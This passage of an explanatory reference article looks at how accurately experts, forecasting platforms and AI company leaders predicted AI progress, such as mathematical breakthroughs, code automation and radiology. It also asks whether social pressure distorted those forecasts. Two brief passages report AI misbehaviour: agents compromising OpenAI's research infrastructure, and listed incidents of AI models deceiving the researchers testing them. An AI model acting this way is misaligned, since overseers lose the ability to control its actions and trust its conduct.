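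In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such a result. Todd reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Bridson and Marcus gave no numbers, so nobody can score their remarks, but both were wrong about the direction of events. In September 2026 Bridson's institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled".

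It was reasonable to discount what Hassabis said, because his company had an obvious interest in the publicity and outsiders couldn't inspect the work. But outsiders' lack of information could also lead them to underestimate AI. The model that solved Navier–Stokes was, according to OpenAI, significantly more capable than the best one it sold, so forecasters who judged AI by trying the public products were seeing an earlier stage of progress.

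### A low number that may not be about AI

Several LEAP experts had a reason for low forecasts that doesn't depend on what AI can do. The Clay Institute does not recognise a solution when somebody announces it. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The solution has to appear in a refereed journal or an equivalent publication.
2. At least two years have to pass.
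3. Mathematicians around the world have to broadly accept it by then.
4. A committee of experts examines it, and the institute decides whether to award the prize.

Perelman's proof took more than seven years to go through this process. Many experts with low forecasts argued that these rules made a positive answer for 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became.

If the forecast is about official recognition, then forecasters were clearly right to doubt it would come by the end of 2027, and even their median forecast of 10% was far too high. For the institute to recognise a solution by then, a journal would have had to publish it by the end of 2025, three and a half months after the LEAP survey closed on 15 September. An expert could have answered 1% and still expected AI to solve Navier–Stokes the following summer.

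If the forecast is about AI finding a correct proof, the waiting period is irrelevant and 10% was too low. The published median combines answers from people who read the question this way and people who thought the waiting period counted, and nobody can now separate the two groups exactly.

The waiting period can't explain most of the scepticism, though. Subtracting two years from the LEAP forecasts gives a 20% chance of a published solution by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2038, which is still slow. A delay of two years, or even eight, makes little difference to ESPAI's median of 2054. Litt was talking about when AI would solve a problem, not about the prize. The Metaculus question requires a peer-reviewed publication but no award, and its median was still in late 2035. Todd explained his 7% entirely in terms of AI's abilities.

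Other details of the rules could delay official recognition until long after the mathematics is done. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute will consider whether OpenAI's solution depends crucially on earlier findings. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) notes that the proof seems to qualify only by using the disputed outside force. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money anyway. After the Riemann proof, the institute confirmed in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind the rules still apply, including broad acceptance based on human understanding, which a computer check of 17 million lines doesn't provide.

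Anyone scoring these forecasts in 2028 will need to check the exact resolution criteria, because under some of them the official answer could still be "no" more than a year after AI solved two of the problems.

### What the sceptics said afterwards

Litt's change of mind is the best documented, because he had also made a bet. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. The AI's cost also had to be comparable to a human's, which they put at about $100,000 a paper. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, and these 3:1 odds implied a 25% chance that AI would succeed.

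On the podcast in January 2026, he still gave roughly 25%, perhaps a little more, and admitted that his forecasts rested mainly on "vibes". In February he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded at the beginning of August, more than three years early, after OpenAI published its ten results. No AI had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon.

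In an interview that month, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explained what he had got wrong. He had noticed in 2025 that the models knew far more mathematics than any human but weren't producing good research, and concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. Some of these abilities were much easier to acquire than he expected, and others were unnecessary because the models' superhuman strengths made up for them. He had also imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but he said AI was doing high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics.

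This helps to explain his Millennium forecast too. In January he had said he would expect more from AI if it produced an interesting new definition, showed good taste in choosing questions, or came up with the beginnings of a theory. Great human mathematicians do these things on the way to a famous proof. A forecaster waiting for AI to do them could easily have seen none of them before September.

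Other people had become more cautious about saying "never" or "not for years". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at a dinner on 19 November when somebody asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and then waking up to the news of the proof.

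Public forecasts moved more slowly. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis was about 2035, even though AI had solved Navier–Stokes ten weeks earlier. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. When somebody asked Claude for the chance that an effort to prove the hypothesis would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. It later concluded that its biggest error was not considering that someone might be asking because the proof already existed.

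Some forecasters may since have overcorrected. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is roughly the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders betting real money raised the implied chance of somebody settling P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low, but calls the jump an overreaction.

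## How accurate were AI companies and other bold predictors?

Leaders of AI companies have mostly overestimated how fast AI would progress, while the surveys and panels mostly underestimated it. Some of the leaders' predictions, such as Demis Hassabis's about Navier–Stokes, came true within months of the date they gave. Others haven't come true, and several confident predictions from the 2010s are years overdue.

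| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | True of Anthropic by January 2026 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Agents "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Disputed, and late at best |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met on time, by OpenAI's own measure |
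| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Not met |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Not met |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless ride-hailing cars in commercial use | 2021 | Abandoned in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | First passengers in 2025, in a handful of cars |

### Ninety percent of the code

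In March 2025, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judges the prediction false even on the most generous reading, that he meant only Anthropic's own code. A little over seven months after the prediction, AI was writing roughly half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%.

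Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he replied "on many teams", but said this was not uniform. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

Redwood Research guessed that the milestone would take 9 to 15 months in all. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, ten months after the prediction, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that AI was producing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If Cherny was right, Amodei's 90% prediction came true about four months late, and his more hedged prediction of "essentially all" came true on time. But the exact month is uncertain, because Cherny was describing his own product and Redwood Research had already found that another employee's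 public claim of 90% was false.

Redwood Research treats Amodei's forecast as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for the failure that occurred. That isn't a miss under the 10% rule. A sceptic who had put 75% on failure would have given the actual result about twice the probability that Amodei did. By that measure, his error was much smaller than the one the superforecasters made on the Olympiad.

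The prediction also mattered less than it seemed to. AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so AI's share of the lines written can rise much faster than the amount of useful work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company with 90% AI-written code would be less than twice as productive as before.

### Agents and interns

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a vaguer prediction in his January 2025 essay *Reflections*. He wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself.) AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists this as missed, though it's hard to see how the prediction could fail, because "may" allows for nothing happening and "the first" requires only a few examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the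 head of Meta, hedged even more in April 2025. He expected that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project in the next year, according to WYSU's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025).

OpenAI's own figures suggest when agents became a large part of its workforce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its human staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. By this measure, Altman was about half a year early, even at a company that builds agents. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

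His next prediction did better. In an October 2025 livestream, he set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced it had reached the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

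OpenAI set this goal, defined it and measured the result, so its reported success is weaker evidence than an outsider's verdict would be. Its data also show that somebody had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Still, the claim had some substance. Before the deadline, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

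An announcement like this is partly a plan. Unlike a survey respondent, OpenAI could assign more people and computing power to the intern if the project fell behind schedule.

### Smarter than any human

In March 2024 Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Jessica Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, grades this "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations, but they still interpret medical scans less well than a panel of radiologists.

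Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is due a little later, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research knows of no other AI company with an official date. To fulfill the forecast, AI must match a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines and be able to work alone for days or weeks. It arguably reaches that level in mathematics already. After the argument over Amodei's 90% prediction, Redwood Research worried that if the other abilities don't arrive in time, Anthropic would admit it late or not at all.

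### Radiologists and robotaxis

Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious that within five years deep learning is going to do better". Most retellings leave out his qualification, quoted in The New Republic, that "It might be 10 years", but that longer deadline has now passed too.

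The audience doesn't seem to have found this bold prediction absurd. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected. Gans himself found the argument compelling. He now distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice depended on how hospitals and insurers work, which was outside Hinton's expertise.

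The advice was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Radiologists are in short supply, and their caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and quicker to produce. Interpreting images takes only about a third of their time, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

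The narrower prediction about diagnosis hasn't come true either. Most radiology programs detect a single condition in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a normal day's scans. The Decoder describes a 2026 test of 16 AI models on 200 cases, which scored both the diagnosis and whether the model was suitably confident in it. The best model got 758 points out of 2,000, and a panel of radiologists got 988.7. The radiologists' score suggests that the cases were difficult, and a specialised program might do better on the one condition it looks for. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He maintained that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

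Carmakers were just as confident. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully driverless cars in commercial ride-hailing by 2021. In 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed the company they had jointly funded to build the technology. In April 2019 Musk told investors that "next year for sure" there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, in a few cars with an employee in each. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. The technology therefore worked in one place by these deadlines, but the companies badly misjudged how long it would take to spread.

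Some forecasts at the time were more cautious. The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo came closest, with 1.45 million. The review lists all its past forecasts in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

### Why two reviews of the record disagree

Todd concluded in October 2026 that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who heard "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated progress.

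Both descriptions fit Amodei's prediction. Taylor graded whether an event had happened by its deadline, so the prediction that AI would write 90% of the code was false. Todd looked at how long events took, and was writing ten months later, when it was clear that the delay had been short. Both descriptions also fit a prediction by Aidan McLau, an OpenAI employee, who in 2024 gave a 60% chance that one of the company's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false, and a later OpenAI model solved one about eight months after the deadline.

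The two reviews also cover different people. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten were too optimistic. But only two of the twelve, Musk's and Amodei's, came from heads of leading AI companies, and several were casual posts on social media. The one fully correct prediction came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that AI would solve at most four tasks from a list of hard ones.

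Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Grading predictions before all their deadlines have passed adds to the problem. Suppose five people predict that something will happen in one, two, three, four and five years, respectively, and it happens in three. The group has no overall bias, but after two years a reviewer can grade only the two shortest predictions, both of which were too optimistic. Forecasts of a benchmark score, such as those in Todd's comparisons of forecasting groups, have the opposite problem, because early results can only show that they were too low.

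Todd's rule allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as its author said. That is reasonable for a six-month prediction, but it would give Hinton's five-year prediction until 2031 and Musk's 2024 prediction until the middle of 2029, so neither would have failed yet. If a prediction never comes true, there is also no delay to measure. Todd was also reviewing 18 months in which AI progressed unusually fast, and predictions made in the same style would have looked much worse in the self-driving industry of 2019.

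Other collections show how far the choice of predictions can determine the result.

| Collection | How its authors chose predictions | Came true by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | Its own, about ten a year | 33 of 69 |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" public ones | 1 of 5 |
| *2025 in AI predictions* | Notable ones its author came across | 1 of 12 |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes further and includes only predictions that have failed or are still open. Its oldest entry is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, so the archive correctly lists the prediction as a failure, but it would have excluded the prediction if a computer had won in 1967.

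### A list fixed in advance

The State of AI Report is a steadier sample because it publishes forecasts each year and grades all of them the next. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial successes. The 2025 forecasts had the worst record on full hits, with two out of ten.

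The forecasts were more accurate about technology and products than about deals and governments. Those made up to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, with half credit for partly correct forecasts, but only 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four forecasts each, so their exact percentages mean little. The typical misses were forecasts of specific deals or valuations, such as a wave of mergers among AI chip companies or a $500 billion valuation for the chip-equipment maker ASML.

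Many of the State of AI Report's missed predictions were too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. In 2021 it predicted that Anthropic would establish itself within a year as a third major research company, next to OpenAI and DeepMind. It also wrongly predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. That investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

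That robot forecast is the only one of the 23 misses in which the authors expected a decline and got growth. The other 22 are events they expected that didn't happen in time. This doesn't show that they were generally too excited about AI, because a forecast that something will happen can fail only if it doesn't, and an event that none of the authors thought of, however large, never appears on the list. Lists like this one can therefore measure overestimates but almost never include the kind of surprise that caught the XPT forecasters.

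The forecasters grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. They predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of a major chart, and counted this as correct, citing a song that reached number 27 in Germany. They also counted as correct a prediction that an image classifier would match the record with ten times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), though the model they credited almost matched it with about five times fewer. The forecasts carry no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The forecasters argue that most of their predictions concern unlikely events, and that somebody who always predicted nothing unusual would score well.

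### What insiders knew and what they were selling

Staff at AI companies see unreleased models and internal data months before anyone else. The figures on agents that OpenAI published in September 2026 described changes its researchers had been watching all year. At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. One team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues because so many people were taking their technical problems to agents. Outside forecasters trying to judge the intern prediction that spring had none of this information.

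Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy. Amodei could have looked up the share of Anthropic's code that AI was writing, but he gave figures from 70% to 90% when the real share was nearer 50%. Redwood Research points out that he had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. It has much more trust in precise claims in Anthropic's formal reports on its models, because more people check those before publication. It also wants executives to keep making short-term predictions that others can score, and worries that criticism like its own could discourage them.

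Commercial interest can also favour modest predictions. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of a company that sells AI tools to radiologists, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of replacing them "didn't really make sense to begin with". He may well be right, but his customers would also welcome that view.

AI companies' own systems have sometimes surprised them. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July 2026 it shut down the service it used for training. It paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. On 7 August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. OpenAI doesn't say what its staff had expected, but they evidently hadn't built their safeguards for agents like these.

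OpenAI underestimated how soon AI would make significant discoveries. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the company as predicting that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By September 2026, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

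## Do researchers hold back expectations their colleagues would dismiss?

AI researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe, but not always in a way that would lead them to hide bold expectations. In a 2022 survey, language researchers greatly overestimated how many colleagues held the boldest view about scaling up AI. Private forecasts were also low, which suggests that most people who underestimated AI meant what they said.

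Social pressure could distort forecasting in three ways. People may state a less extreme view than they hold. They may adopt what they wrongly believe is the group's view. Or they may never write the forecasting question, which leaves no forecast to check.

Suppose a department head asks ten researchers when AI will write publishable mathematics. Seven privately expect it within five years, but all ten answer "twenty years" because nobody wants to look gullible. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you privately think because you expect others to disapprove. Each of the seven has heard nine colleagues say "twenty years" and concludes that hardly anyone shares their expectation. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what their colleagues privately believe. A new student in the room who had no opinion may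 sincerely adopt the twenty-year figure.

An anonymous questionnaire would reveal what the seven think. It wouldn't change the student's answer, because the student now believes it.

Kuran used preference falsification, the practice of misrepresenting one's real views under social pressure, to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. People differ in how many others must speak up before they will, so a few outspoken people can lead many others to speak. Public opinion then changes sharply even though private opinion has hardly changed.

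### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

The simplest way to detect pluralistic ignorance is to ask people for their own view and for their guess at everyone else's. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did this in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. They put 32 contested statements to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents guessed the level of agreement by choosing one of five bands, each 20 percentage points wide.

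| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% | under 59% |
| Text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

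The survey's largest gap between expected and actual agreement was on scaling. A researcher who believed in scaling in mid-2022 would have thought that nearly half the field agreed, and so would have had little reason to feel alone, but doubters outnumbered believers by almost five to one. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models didn't reflect what most researchers thought.

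The statement is strong, and a person could reject it while still expecting language models to improve a lot. But the answers suggest that the field's doubts about scaling were sincere.

Part of the gap may come from guesswork. When people don't know how many colleagues agree, their guesses spread out and the average drifts towards 50%, which creates a gap on any lopsided question. But this can't explain the answers about linguistics. Half the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half thought the same of built-in expert knowledge, yet respondents underestimated these shares by 12 to 19 points.

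Respondents guessed their colleagues' opinions about AGI fairly accurately. Among them, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, and 58% thought NLP researchers should make understanding it a significant priority. Their guesses about how colleagues would answer split similarly. If many researchers had held these views but kept quiet because the subject was taboo, the guesses should have been far too low.

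The sample wasn't typical of the field. Of the respondents, 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% lived in the US, while 35% of the members of the field's main professional association did. People who follow arguments on Twitter may overestimate support for whichever view is loudest there. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

### Guesses about conscious computers

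A later survey found AI experts making the opposite error. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in early 2025 how likely it was that "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. Participants also guessed the median answer of their own expert group, and part of their pay depended on how accurate those guesses were.

| Group | People | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
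|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The 18-point error among AI experts is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may discourage people from saying that digital minds could arrive soon, which would make this view look rarer than it is. One of their more mundane explanations is that the survey may have attracted people who took digital minds seriously, and participants may not have allowed for that.

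The table gives some support to this second explanation. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants seem to have had a similar idea of what experts in general think, and adjusted it little for the specific group they were asked about. A larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which Caviola also worked on, found a median estimate of a 50% chance by 2050, so the typical figure for 2040 must have been lower. The AI experts' guess of 32% may therefore have been reasonable for AI researchers in general, even though it was wrong for the 18 who took part.

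People with unusual views can also overestimate how many others share them. Karger and colleagues report that the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. These participants' own forecasts were particularly extreme only for the distant future, which Karger and colleagues link to the fact that nobody expects embarrassing feedback on a forecast for 2100. On that account, they held back in nearer-term forecasts because they could be embarrassed by being proved wrong, rather than by being laughed at for raising the subject.

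### Would anything make alarm respectable?

The best-known argument that embarrassment distorts thinking about AI is Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups.

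Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and so sees only calm faces. A fire alarm helps because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would never be an equivalent for AI, because people could argue about the meaning of any sign short of AGI itself.

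Yudkowsky's main evidence about AI researchers is a story from a conference. Most members of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Systems had recently scored 50% to 60% on these, and a breakthrough a few months later still didn't reach 80%.

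Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had been saying what their audience approved of, without consulting any model of future progress. But this is one panel, as remembered by someone who disagreed with it. His question was also hard to answer on the spot. Anyone who thought AGI was decades away could safely have named it, but he had asked for the *least* impressive feat, and a wrong answer would have been embarrassing.

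The story isn't really about people hiding their expectations either, since Yudkowsky thinks most of the panel had no proper forecast to hide. Only the two who stayed quiet might have been withholding one, and he doesn't say what they thought.

He also cites the first ESPAI survey, in which researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task within 44 years, but put the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 121 years. He attributes these answers partly to a sense of what it was socially desirable to say. A commenter on the essay suggested that the gap came from the order of the questions. Before being asked about all occupations, respondents had given dates for four particular jobs and then for a job they expected to be automated especially late, so to be consistent they had to choose a later date for all occupations.

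Ignorance explains Yudkowsky's historical examples better than social pressure does. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. He was speaking to his closest collaborator, so he had little reason to hide a more optimistic forecast.

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, lead author on the 2023 ESPAI paper, disputes the comparison with fire alarms. She points out that real alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks concern about a danger usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking first.

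She also notes that Darley and Latané preferred a slightly different explanation of their results, in which people fail to see the smoke as dangerous because everyone around them looks relaxed. Researchers who are only embarrassed to share their real forecast will still give it in private, but those reassured by calm colleagues will give a low number there too.

Later events partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. Expecting AGI soon became much more respectable, though no single event made it so. By March 2025 Anthropic was telling the US government to expect "powerful AI" within about two years. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, writing that such statements might start to become acceptable when the signs were blatant, very near the end.

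That flexibility makes his prediction hard to test. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* tries to define an alarm in advance, roughly as something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the writer Brian Christian did at the time. But it is hard to measure how worried people sound, and a sudden change could mean that they had been hiding their fears or that they had just learned something. *The Lemoine Effect*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists incidents that people once said would count as warnings, such as AI models deceiving the researchers testing them, and complains that the world did nothing in response. It also calls the incidents relatively small, which means many people may have honestly judged that they didn't matter much.

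### Did superforecasters think as a group?

Some readers of the XPT results suspected groupthink among the superforecasters. People who do well in tournaments may learn to defer to other superforecasters because this usually improves their scores, and then keep doing so on subjects none of them knows well.

The tournament's design allows a partial test. Ezra Karger, who led it, describes the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then worked in teams with people like themselves, then in mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts.

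The superforecasters' forecasts for MATH scores and training costs were already low in the first stage and rose somewhat later, so discussion during the tournament didn't cause the low forecasts, though habits from earlier tournaments might have. The experts' spending forecasts are better evidence of herding, because they started higher and fell after the experts talked to superforecasters. But the experts may have lowered them because they found the superforecasters' arguments convincing.

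One participant, a biology expert, wrote afterwards in an online comment that they had gone with everyone else's predictions on AI questions because they didn't have much to contribute. Another participant felt pressure in the opposite direction and compared the tournament to a push poll, a survey designed to change people's opinions, because answering question after question about how humanity might die out seemed to encourage people to take the danger seriously.

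Any pressure to agree was too weak to bring experts and superforecasters together on human extinction. After four months, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger as saying there was "very little convergence".

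Herding is a bigger worry on platforms such as Metaculus, where forecasters can usually see the crowd's number. Individuals often have good reason to move towards it, because the crowd's median tends to beat a typical member, but doing so makes the crowd less informative. Averaging 80 people's forecasts, with errors of the same typical size, cuts the error to about a ninth if their errors are independent, but only to about half if the errors have a correlation of 0.25.

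People can make similar errors without copying each other, for instance by reading the same articles or applying the same rule of thumb. To distinguish copying from these other causes, a platform could hide the crowd's forecast from a random half of its forecasters. For questions nobody can settle soon, Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022 to reward people for predicting other forecasters' judgements, which could give them another reason to move towards the group's view.

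### Questions that nobody wrote

Opinion surveys are poor at finding subjects that people avoid. Michael and colleagues chose issues that researchers already discussed often and disagreed about in public. This was sensible for their purpose, but their survey would have missed an expectation that nobody dared to mention.

Human extinction may be a subject on which researchers held back. When Karger looked for earlier forecasts, he found a quick conference survey, a few policy reports, and estimates by individuals. One of the most cited sources was a table of personal estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Researchers may have avoided the subject because it sounded like science fiction, but the questions were also a lot of work to write. According to Rodriguez and Harris' interview, Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI"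 for everything from annoyance to extinction. Participants received about three pages explaining what counted as an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

### Low forecasts without an audience

If many people were hiding bold expectations, their private forecasts should have been more accurate. Yet ESPAI respondents, who filled in a questionnaire on their own, expected AI to need years to write a good school essay, and it could do so within months. Hypermind paid its forecasters for accuracy, but their forecasts for the MATH benchmark were still far too low. Traders on Manifold, who can use pseudonyms, also expected AI to take longer than it did to solve major mathematical conjectures.

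Fear of ridicule also does not easily explain why superforecasters expected less progress on AI benchmarks than AI experts did. Such fear should have held back the experts more, since they had colleagues in the field whose opinion could affect their careers and most superforecasters did not.

Researchers' private survey answers also changed after ChatGPT. The ESPAI forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If researchers had secretly expected fast progress all along, their public statements could have changed a lot, but their survey answers should have changed much less.

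None of this rules out the example of the student who sincerely adopts a mistaken group view. Gary Marcus publicly ridiculed Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics as "pure fantasy", and people who hear enough remarks like that may come to believe them. An experiment could test this by asking researchers for their own forecasts and their guesses at their colleagues' forecasts, then telling a random half what their colleagues had actually answered. If that half then revised their own forecasts towards those answers, their mistaken idea of the group had probably been affecting their forecasts.

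Inside AI companies, the pressure may favour bold forecasts. Most staff expect rapid progress, and executives can attract investors and recruits by predicting it. An engineer who privately expected slow progress might find it easier to keep quiet. Many company predictions came true late or not at all, which fits this explanation but fits sincere optimism among people who chose to work there equally well. Telling the two apart would require an anonymous survey of what staff expect and what they think their colleagues expect, like the one Michael and colleagues gave language researchers.

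## Did the surprises cluster around outcomes the field dismissed?

The surprises mostly did not cluster around outcomes the field had dismissed. In a tally of twenty settled AI outcomes, nine happened although forecasters thought them unlikely, and there is evidence that someone mocked the prediction beforehand in only one of those nine cases. Forecasters also underestimated exam scores and company revenue, which people discussed without embarrassment.

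### Twenty outcomes

The table is this reference's own tally. An outcome counts as "expected" if a group of forecasters gave it at least an even chance of happening by the date shown. For two predictions from the 2010s that had no group forecast, the outcome counts as expected if a leading figure or company predicted it confidently. Where a group forecast a score or a sum of money and the result was much higher, the outcome is defined as reaching roughly the actual level. An outcome qualifies for the last column only if people ridiculed or avoided it before the result was known, so reasoned doubt doesn't qualify.

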